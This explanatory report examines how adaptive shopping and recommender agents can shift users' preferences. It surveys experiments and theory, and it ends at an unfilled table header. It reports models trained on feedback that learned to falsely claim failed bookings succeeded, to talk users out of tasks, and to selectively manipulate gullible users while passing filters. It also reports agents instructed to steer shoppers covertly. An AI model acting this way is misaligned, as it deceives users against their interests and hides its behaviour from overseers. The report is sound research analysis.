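# Preference manipulation by AI agents that adapt to the user during a conversation

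## What it means for a conversation to change a preference

An adaptive conversational agent talks with a person and chooses each message based on that person's earlier replies. One example is Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. A customer types what they are looking for, and the agent asks questions, proposes products and responds to objections. The operator, the company that deploys the agent and sets its goal, may earn more from some purchases than from others, because its margins are higher or a sponsor pays for promotion. Besides finding what the customer wants, such an agent could shift what the customer wants toward the purchases that earn the operator more. Researchers call this preference manipulation, but they disagree about how to define both "preference" and "manipulation".

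A shopper with 15 euros asks for a cheap black T-shirt. Zac and Gal (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with chats of this kind, reported in *The price of advice*. In a later ProMarket article, they quote two replies that participants received. The first included the question "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium" and the suggestion of a difference in comfort and style. The second listed some shirts under 15 euros, followed by the argument that a shirt for regular wear was worth a bit more money because a better one would last longer and might save money in the end. Suppose the shopper reads a message like these, hesitates, and buys the more expensive shirt.

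Made-up numbers can illustrate the different things that could have happened. Suppose she values a shirt at 5 euros for each year she can wear it. The cheap shirt costs 6 euros and she expects it to last two years, so it is worth 10 euros to her, 4 more than its price. The premium shirt costs 12 euros and she expects it to last three years, so it is worth 15 euros to her, 3 more than its price. Without the conversation, she would therefore buy the cheap shirt.

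Suppose the agent leaves the cheap shirt out of its suggestions. She buys the premium one, which still leaves her 3 euros ahead, and her beliefs and preferences haven't changed. This is only a choice shift, which means that she picks something different from what she would have picked without the agent's influence. If the agent instead convinces her that the premium shirt will last four years, it now leaves her 8 euros ahead, and she buys it because of a belief shift, a change of mind about the facts. In a third case, she still expects the cheap shirt to last two years and the premium one three, but the talk of comfort and style makes her care more about having a decent shirt to wear, so a year of wear is now worth 7 euros to her. The cheap shirt then leaves her 8 euros ahead and the premium one 9. This is a preference shift, a change in how much a person wants a thing or values a feature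 while their beliefs about the facts stay the same.

A shopper who buys the better shirt after talking with an agent might have come to prefer it while browsing alone, and the receipt would be the same. The agent is therefore responsible only for the induced shift, which is the part of the change beyond what would have happened under a stated comparison, such as a neutral agent or no agent.

Economists often assume that a choice reveals a preference, which hides these differences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. They distinguish preferences, which concern how the world ought to be, from cognitive states, which concern how it is. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot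 infer both a person's rationality and their preferences from choices without making assumptions about what is good for people. Zac and Gal conclude that conversational recommenders shape consumer preferences, but their main result is about spending, so it is evidence of a choice shift. If the durability message has an effect, it is on beliefs, while the "premium" message may affect wants.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge that researchers also use "preference" for beliefs, and leave a finer vocabulary to future work. The distinction between beliefs and values matters for judging a changed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when someone's preference changes through learning or reasoning, the new preference is better informed than the old one.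 A genuine change of values gives no such reason to rank the new preference above the old. For example, a shopper can check a false claim about cotton by examining the cotton, but there is no comparable way to check whether it is better to care more about cotton than before.

### Preferences that people build while deciding

The arithmetic above assumes that the shopper arrived with a number in mind. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence, collected by psychologists since the early 1970s, that people often have no such number. In one study, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. People split about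 evenly when choosing between the bets, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot above it.

A person who ranks two things one way when choosing and the other way when pricing has no single ranking for an observer to discover. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding that people do this, but they replicated it even after controlling for thirteen possible flaws. Later work attributed most of the reversals to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize. Asking for a price seems to make people give more weight to the money on offer, and when researchers replaced cash prizes with things like a cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A shopper may therefore rank two shirts differently depending on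 whether an agent asks what she would pay for each or which she likes better.

Preferences also depend on the set of options. The preface to *The Construction of Preference* (2006), edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes buyers who would choose a small television over a medium one. When a large television is added to the display, many of them favour the medium one, even though they have learned nothing new about either of the first two.

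Slovic applies the constructive view of preferences to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it may apply less to buying a T-shirt. He also reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Most adults have bought a black T-shirt before, so the shopper probably has firm preferences about colour and price but almost none about fabric weight. An agent would probably have the most room to influence preferences that aren't yet firm.

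A conversation can still change a preference that isn't fixed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train language models, treats someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference, which can be measured. Likewise, if the shopper would take the cheap shirt in three conversations out of four, and a particular agent lowers that to one in four, the agent has changed her preference even though she never had a fixed ranking. Measuring this change requires comparing different ways of conducting the conversation, since she may have had no settled preference beforehand.

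Such shifts may also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that changed while people were making a decision had returned to baseline a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions. When the parcel arrives, the shopper may no longer care about the premium cotton she paid for.

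### Why an agent should sometimes help

If people build preferences as they decide, it is not obvious that an adviser helps them by staying out of the process. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should deliberately take part in it. Their example is a novice who wants hiking boots but has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. Asking her what lug depth she prefers is useless until someone explains it.

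One study sorts product features by what a buyer needs in order to form a preference. For a search feature, such as price or size, a question is enough. For an experience feature, the buyer has to see examples, because she knows what she likes only when she sees it. For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation. To test this scheme, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and were each asked about ten features. They could answer, or ask for examples or an explanation, and all of them asked for help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

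In a test built on this model, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 led simulated shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it received their full list of preferences at the start. When it had to help them form those preferences over five turns, it succeeded 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested got above 56% in fashion, films or books. The errors came largely from how little the shoppers learned about what they wanted.

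The case for helping is persuasive, but the evidence doesn't show whether people's preferences depended on the examples they saw. The sweater study counted any non-empty written answer as a preference, so the 85% shows that people had something to say after seeing examples, but not that they would have said the same after seeing different ones. The model gives each shopper a target item from the outset, and that target fixes the "right" value for every feature. An agent can make such a shopper aware of a preference but cannot give her a wrong one, and Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers never revise a preference once they have formed it. An agent can give real shoppers a wrong preference, and it helps them using the same methods a salesman uses, such as picking which examples to show and explaining why lyocell is worth the money.

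Still, the argument is enough to reject the simplest rule, that any change in what a person wants is manipulation. That rule would forbid the explanation of lug depth. It would probably forbid the question about price too, since eliciting a preference also helps form it, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* after surveying the psychology. The rule also makes no exception for changes that people ask for. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, and a system that kept his tastes fixed would do him a disservice.

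Doctors faced this difficulty earlier. Slovic recounts an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who give information and leave the decision to the patient. If the patient's preferences form during the consultation, the doctor is helping to construct them, intentionally or not. MacLean thought doctors should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple guidelines for telling when they have succeeded.

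### Where help ends and manipulation begins

Ashton and Franklin attribute to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum the view that manipulation has to be hidden. They reject it, siding with Benn and Lazar, who hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how it works. In the T-shirt chats the pitch is open, and one message calls the shirt slightly higher priced, but the reason for the pitch could be hidden. Zac and Gal told one version of ChatGPT to steer people toward more expensive products, and participants did not detect it. They also tested ordinary chatbots, though, and their article does not say which system wrote the two quoted messages. If the steering version wrote them, the shopper did not know that the chatbot she took for an adviser had been told to sell. If ordinary ChatGPT did, there may have been no hidden sales goal, in which case the same words would not be manipulation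 if manipulation has to be hidden. Disclosure also does not necessarily weaken the effect. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot promoting an investment fund was just as influential when they presented it as the bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest.

Cass Sunstein, whom Franklin and colleagues cite, considers influence manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The durability message does fairly well on this test. It gives a reason, and the shopper can ask herself whether a 12-euro shirt really outlasts a 6-euro one, but it backs the reason with "Trust me" and no evidence. The other message gives her less to think about, because "feels a little more premium" only attaches a pleasant word to the shirt. But ordinary decisions are full of such cues. If adding a large television makes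 people want the medium one, then many choices bypass reflection even when no one is manipulating the chooser, and the test becomes a matter of degree.

Another test is whether the change serves the person. In Richard Thaler's slogan "nudge, not sludge", also quoted here from Franklin and colleagues, a nudge is good influence that makes it easier for people to do what is good for them, and sludge is bad influence that serves the influencer at their expense. The test is easy to apply to the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, because one of the two funds was better in every respect, and the chatbot that promoted the worse one cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It is harder to apply to the T-shirt. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in Amazon ratings between what people bought with and without a chatbot, which suggests that shoppers got little for the extra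 money, though star ratings are a rough guide to comfort or wear. When the preference itself has changed, the test becomes circular, because the result depends on whether one judges the purchase by the old preference or the new one. In the worked example, the shopper who values a year of wear at 5 euros loses a euro by buying the premium shirt instead of the cheap one, but once she values it at 7 euros, she gains a euro from the same purchase.

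Philosophers and economists have tried to avoid this circularity by appealing to what a person would want after calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard is not neutral, because some people feel that their true preferences show in the emotional parts of their lives. Favouring the reflective self therefore relies on a preference about preferences.

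Ashton and Franklin build their own test on that idea. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Franklin and colleagues add the preference-change preference, which is about how one's preferences change. A person may be glad to acquire a taste by learning but object to being tricked into it. A shopper who thinks of herself as thrifty would disown her new interest in premium cotton, while one who has been meaning to dress better would be pleased with it. On this account, the two cases should be judged differently even though their transcripts could be identical. Ashton and Franklin therefore hold that no causal analysis of what a system did can by itself separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

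They suggest asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers before the film starts. An agent could ask the shopper whether she would like to hear the case for spending more. They acknowledge that a system could get around this by changing her meta-preferences first and then changing her preferences with full permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, which would make this slower, but they leave open how hard it would be. Another problem is that few people have a settled view on how their taste in T-shirts ought to develop, and a shopper asked for one in the middle of a purchase may construct it on the spot, like her other preferences.

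Kanwal and Tran want influence to meet several conditions, including that people endorse the result on reflection and that it rests on sound information. They also require protection against manipulation, so they still need a definition of it. The first two tests above are more practical because an outsider can apply them to the operator's instructions and the transcript without first deciding what is good for the shopper or what sort of person she hopes to be. This report therefore defines steering as any influence, open or hidden, on a person toward the operator's goal, and manipulation as steering that is hidden from the person or works by impairing their judgement. This definition of manipulation is narrower than Ashton and Franklin's, which is roughly a deliberate change of someone's preferences by an outside party without permission. It excludes some open, well-argued steering that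 the shopper would later regret.

### What a live agent adds to a banner or a ranked list

A banner for premium T-shirts is also meant to influence shoppers, as is a shop's choice to list its more expensive shirts first, but shoppers have had years to get used to both. Zac and Gal describe how search engines, paid influencers and marketplaces used to have separate roles, so consumers could decide how much weight to give each. A conversational agent combines these roles. It finds the shirts, compares them and recommends one, with nothing to mark where advice stops and promotion starts. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) predicts that suggestions inside natural conversation will replace the advertisements and revenue-based rankings that platforms now use to make money from search, and argues that advertising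 rules will therefore need revision.

The other difference is that the user can reply to the agent. Suppose the shopper says that she only wants the shirt for painting the kitchen. A banner about comfort and style would not change. A ranked list may adjust to her clicks, but it cannot ask her questions or respond to an objection. The agent can drop style at once, ask how often she paints, and then argue that the shirt is durable. If that fails too, it can use her reply to shape the next message. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends asking questions, offering options and adjusting to feedback as the way to find out what a user wants. Whether this process discovers the user's preference or changes it depends a good deal on the goal the operator has set.

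The operator can see a sale more easily than the preference behind it. Conversion is the share of visitors or conversations that end in a purchase, a booking or some other action the seller counts. An offline measure is calculated outside the live conversation, using sales records, logged dialogues or simulated customers, which are language models that play the buyer. A holdout group is a set of people whom the operator or a researcher randomly assigns to no agent or to a neutral one, so that their outcomes show what would have happened otherwise. When a shopper buys the more expensive of two T-shirts, the sale adds the same amount to conversion whether the agent hid the cheaper shirt, changed her estimate of how long the expensive one lasts, or changed how much she cares about durability. A holdout group can show that the agent caused the more expensive purchases, but someone has to measure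 shoppers' beliefs and preferences separately to learn which of the three happened.

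## Why an agent rewarded for sales may learn to change what people want

Each message from a conversational agent changes the situation in which it chooses the next one, and the operator earns money only at the end, if the shopper buys. Computer scientists model such problems, including ones like the T-shirt conversation, as Markov decision processes. At turn t, the agent sees sₜ, the record of the conversation so far, but not θₜ, the shopper's state of mind, which includes how much she cares about price, durability or comfort. The agent picks a message aₜ. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next record sₜ₊₁ and state of mind θₜ₊₁, given sₜ, θₜ and aₜ. The reward Rₜ is the operator's margin if she buys at turn t, and zero otherwise. A policy π is a rule that picks a message for every possible record, and the horizon H is the number of turns over which the agent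 adds up its rewards. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H turns.

In this model, changing what the shopper wants is worth whatever it adds to the expected margin. Suppose the shop earns 2 euros on the cheap shirt, A, and 6 euros on the premium shirt, B. The agent makes one offer, and the conversation ends when the shopper accepts or declines it. If the agent offers A straight away, she buys with probability 0.5, so the expected margin is 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 euro. If it offers B straight away, she buys with probability 0.1, for an expected margin of 0.1 × 6 = 0.60 euros. If it spends one turn praising B before offering it, the probability that she buys B rises to 0.3 and the expected margin to 0.3 × 6 = 1.80 euros.

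An agent with a horizon of one turn offers A, while an agent with a horizon of two turns praises B first and then offers it. Both have the same reward and the same information about shoppers, and nobody has told either to change what shoppers want, so the longer horizon is enough to produce this behavior. Praising B would still earn more margin than offering A even if 44% of shoppers lost patience and left during the extra turn. However, praise cuts the share of shoppers who buy anything from 50% to 30%, so an agent rewarded for conversion instead of margin would still offer A.

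The operator could correct for this by penalizing the agent for the change it causes. Let b₀ be the probability that the shopper would buy B without the agent's influence, b the probability with it, and λ the penalty per unit of change. The agent's score is then its expected margin minus λ × (b − b₀). With λ = 5, praising B lowers the score by 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.00, from 1.80 to 0.80. Offering A scores 1.00, so the two-turn agent goes back to the cheap shirt. Any λ above 4 would have the same effect. However, the operator has to know b₀, which it can't observe in a shopper who has already heard the praise.

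The example also doesn't specify whether the praise changed her preferences or her beliefs about B. Most of the theory doesn't distinguish between the two either, because it uses a single variable like θ to represent everything that affects a person's response.

### Learning to tamper with users

Researchers first analysed this incentive in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.

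They use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why a model of the problem needs a hidden variable. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because the subject interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' interests therefore affect their later clicks, even though the system has never measured those interests. The articles they read may in turn change their interests. This creates a causal path from the recommendation to the user's interests, then to later clicks, and finally to the reward.

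Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions based on this path. User tampering is learnable if the system can change the user's interests and would gain reward by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. In the T-shirt example, the two-turn agent's praise meets the second definition because the agent would offer A if praise had no effect. The influence need not be hidden or harmful to count. An agent that had learned to explain lug depth because informed hikers buy more boots would also be exploiting user tampering.

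Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to preference manipulation. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the function that scores it. In a recommender, the scoring rule stays fixed, for example at one point per click, while the user, who is part of the system's environment, changes. Several remedies also require that the data the system sees reveal nothing about the user's hidden interests. A recommender needs a record of past responses to learn what works, and a sales agent that ignored a shopper's replies could not adapt to her. Designers could instead score the system by a model of the user's original interests, but this would serve her badly if her interests later changed for reasons of her own.

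To test whether a system would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each article from the other side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own, an assumption based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised. The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action leads to.

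With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in the simulation, and the system recommended what they already liked.

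The experimenters wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such a rule, but not that real readers follow one. The gain was also small, since a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this more worrying, because repeated training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a safer one was about as good. It is also encouraging for operators, since it suggests they might be able to rule out the tampering without losing much reward.

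### Penalising the shift that a system induces

The penalty in the T-shirt example simplifies a proposal by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They want designers to estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would change its users. The method uses records of what past users saw and chose to train a model that predicts a user's next preferences. It then simulates the same users with the new recommender, feeding each predicted choice back in as if it had happened.

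The designers then need a baseline for the simulated preferences. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences people would develop if they could access and process all content, with no system narrowing the selection. Since nobody can collect such data, they use the preferences users would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the result the natural preference shift. They measure the distance between the induced and natural shifts by taking the items a person chose under the new recommender and calculating how much less she would have valued them with her natural preferences. A person who has come to love what the system shows her scores high on engagement, but the distance is large if she would have found those items worthless with her natural preferences.

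In their simulation, each user's preference is a direction on a circle. Users near certain directions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences toward them. A recommender with a long horizon did this and scored 7.49 on engagement, while one that looked only one step ahead scored 5.71. When the researchers judged the same choices by users' natural preferences, the ranking reversed, with the long-horizon system scoring −1.09 and the short-horizon one 2.01. The short-horizon system also shifted preferences, but less.

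Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-horizon system whose reward also counted how users' initial and natural preferences would rate each choice. Its score under natural preferences rose to 4.57, while engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the long-horizon system trained without these ratings. They describe this loss as slight, but engagement was also lower than with the short-horizon system, so an operator whose income depends on engagement would have a reason to leave the ratings out of the reward.

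Those scores rely on knowing the simulated users' true preferences, but no shop knows its customers' true preferences. When the researchers trained and judged the systems using only the model learned from past behaviour, the method still correctly ranked the penalised system higher. But it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. If that error is typical, an operator who estimates induced shifts from its own data will tend to underestimate the worst ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that in 2022 nobody had measured how much of it occurs in practice.

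### Which preferences should count

A penalty on induced shifts treats the preferences a person would otherwise have had as the right ones to judge by. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice of which preferences to judge by is defensible. Their model resembles the one above, but the reward is the person's own evaluation of what happens. It is written R_θ because it depends on the person's state of mind, θ. An action that changes θ therefore also changes how the person judges that action and everything after it.

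In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state of mind, Bob rates this exposure at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100 and wants it to continue. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third. Its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both the natural and the converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity.

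They also prove a more general result for cases in which the system can cause a single, irreversible change in a person's state of mind. If the system can achieve a higher average rating per step after the change than the best it could achieve without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses only a limited amount of reward while changing the person, but the gain keeps accumulating. The same arithmetic applies to a shop with regular customers. In the T-shirt example, a shopper who permanently came to prefer premium shirts would bring in 0.80 euros more per visit. Even if persuading her cost the shop 10 euros in lost sales, it would recover that money after 13 visits.

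A short horizon prevents influence that takes time to work or to be rewarded, but it also keeps delayed harms from counting against the agent. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Likewise, a sales agent whose horizon ends at checkout has no incentive to avoid overselling a shirt that the customer will return.

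Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system, and find a problem with each.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
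| Initial reward | By the preferences she started with | She may get stuck with them, or the system may still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on those, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current preferences, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
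| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | By whether every set of preferences she could have rates the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

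A system that serves someone's initial preferences could still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be one.

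Three of the eight objectives compare the system with inaction, and a penalty on induced shifts also needs a baseline, but no baseline is neutral. If the operator uses the preferences the shopper arrived with, everything she learns during the conversation counts as a shift. If it uses a shop with no agent, the baseline includes the influence of the shop's banners and the order in which it lists its shirts. A random recommender also has effects. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users who saw random items drifted to a different part of the circle from where the other systems pushed them.

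These choices can change what the agent does. Suppose the operator measures the effect of the praise against a neutral agent that only asks how often the shopper will wear the shirt, and that this question alone raises her chance of buying B from 0.1 to 0.2. The praise then adds only 0.1, the penalty of 5 subtracts 0.50, and the agent's score is 1.80 − 0.50 = 1.30. Asking the neutral question and then offering B scores 0.2 × 6 = 1.20, and offering A still scores 1.00. Praising B now has the highest score, so the penalty no longer prevents it as it did under the old baseline.

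Even an agreed baseline would only show how much the agent had changed the shopper, not whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers in Bob's case could describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, Bob might dread exercise until a coach gets him started, and afterwards be glad of it. A penalty would discourage the coaching as much as the conspiracy theories. Ashton and Franklin similarly call the 2022 method's reasoning promising but its execution lacking, because the natural shift does not reflect which changes people would welcome.

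Part of this debate is irrelevant to a sales agent. Carroll and colleagues show that unwanted influence is hard to avoid even in a system designed purely for the user's benefit, but an agent that maximises margin serves the shopper's preferences, old or new, only where they lead to a sale. A baseline is still useful for measuring such an agent's influence, as long as whoever reports the figure says which baseline it uses.

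### Where the agent's goal comes from

The theory above assumes that the agent learned its behaviour from a reward, but an agent can also promote the premium shirt because it was instructed to, or because a sponsor is paying for the promotion.

An instruction is the simplest of these. The operator writes it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before the conversation, as Zac and Gal did when they told ChatGPT to steer people toward expensive products. The model doesn't need practice on shoppers, since its training text already contains a great deal of human selling. It also doesn't need to work out whether praise increases earnings, and may praise B simply because it was instructed to, even where offering A would earn more. The theory of learned incentives therefore explains little about this case, but anyone who can read the prompt can see the goal.

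A training reward can lead an agent to influence what customers want without anyone intending it. The operator rewards margin, the agent tries different approaches on real or simulated customers, and training strengthens those that earned more, even though the prompt might say only "help the customer". An operator could also reward the influence directly. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on the user-tampering simulation by training recommenders with rewards designed to encourage the manipulation of users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a possible future use of the technology and does not claim that anyone is doing it now.

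A sponsor's payment changes what a sale is worth. Suppose the shop's margin on B is only 3 euros. Praising B and then offering it would bring in 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 euros, so the agent should offer A. If the brand pays the shop another 3 euros for each B shirt sold, the shop earns 6 euros per sale and praising B becomes the better policy again. The payment affects the agent only if the operator includes it in the agent's reward or instructions. If the brand instead pays each time its shirt appears on the screen, the operator earns money for showing the shirt, whether or not the shopper comes to want it.

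In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence as how much an intervention changes the probability that the system recommends a product or the user selects it. For the T-shirt, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the influence is 0.2. Paid advertising, a platform's promotion of its own products, and text that outsiders plant in product descriptions to sway the model can all have the same effect on the shopper. Qiu and Mei argue that they still need different responses: disclosure for advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-promotion, and better security for planted text. They also distinguish four levels of influence, which are mentioning a product, framing information, redirecting what users do, and shaping preferences over the long term. They find that research and existing products concentrate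 on the first level and that the deeper levels remain poorly understood.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

The simulated recommenders chose from a short menu of items, whereas language models can say almost anything. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence users in the same way. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the model to produce more of what earned a thumbs up, until user satisfaction stopped rising.

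The experiment closest to shopping involved an assistant that books things like flights. The booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant reported the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather. The false confirmation changes what the user believes about the booking, while the question about the weather may make the user want to go less, which lets the assistant avoid a task it cannot complete.

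In another experiment, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the users went ahead. The researchers had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, a setup the researchers admit is unrealistic.

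The most influential result comes from Williams and colleagues, who simulated therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get positive feedback from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful impulses and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Many of the descriptions implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result also held without such hints. A sales agent could similarly learn to push the premium shirt only on shoppers whose replies suggest that they will give in. Its average behaviour across all shoppers could still look harmless.

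Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking experiment, this filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

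These experiments provide limited evidence about sales agents. The reward was a thumbs up, not a purchase, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. The prolonged persuasion that the theory predicts therefore did not appear. The results also held for another model family, Gemma-2, including a version with 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

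No real person took part, either. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. That supports the idea that training on human approval can produce deception. But the models changed what people believed, and nothing suggests that they also changed what people wanted.

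### How far people would have to move

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, the 2022 recommender study specified directions in which users became more predictable, and Williams and colleagues wrote instructions for the models that played gameable users. The simulations therefore show that training can find and exploit a weakness, but they cannot show whether real shoppers have that weakness or how large it is.

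In the T-shirt example, praising B is more profitable than offering the cheap shirt only if 6 × b is greater than 1.00, so the praise has to raise the chance of a sale from 10% to more than 16.7%. If a turn of praise raises real shoppers' chance of buying B by only three percentage points, the agent earns more by offering the cheap shirt, however far ahead it plans. If the shop earned 12 euros on B, offering it immediately would already bring in 1.20 on average, and any increase in the chance of a sale would add to that. The incentive therefore depends on the shop's margins as well as on how shoppers respond to praise, and an operator knows its margins far better.

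However, the change may not last. If it fades as quickly as the shifts Simon et al. found, a strategy that depends on permanently changing regular customers would be less effective. The fading would matter much less for an agent that asks for payment two minutes later, unless enough customers returned their shirts. Only experiments with real people can show how much a few messages from an agent can change what someone buys, and whether what they want changes too.

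## Shopping experiments with sponsored products

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far an agent could change which eBook people chose. The 2,012 participants were Americans who read eBooks at least once in a typical week, and each chose one to keep. They chose from 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, taken from two lists of the decade's best books on Goodreads, a website for readers.

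Most participants told a chat agent what they felt like reading. The agent searched the catalogue and displayed the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly picked as the sponsored book. The other participants used an ordinary search page, where two of every ten results were sponsored.

Drawing the sponsored books at random provides a baseline that operators rarely have. A reader's favourite has a one-in-five chance of being sponsored, so if nothing pushes her toward sponsored books, she will pick one 20% of the time whatever her tastes are, and anything above that is an induced shift.

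The experiment had five arms. In the search placement arm, sponsored books came first on each page of results. In the chat placement arm, the sponsored book came first in the row of five, but the agent was told to ignore sponsorship and participants saw the catalogue's own descriptions. In the persuasion arm, the agent was told to convince people to choose the sponsored book and never to disclose this. The labelled arm used the same persuasion, but participants were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books had a "Sponsored" label. In the concealed arm, the agent was told to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice. Each chat arm was split among five language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

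Afterwards, participants answered questions about bias and decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
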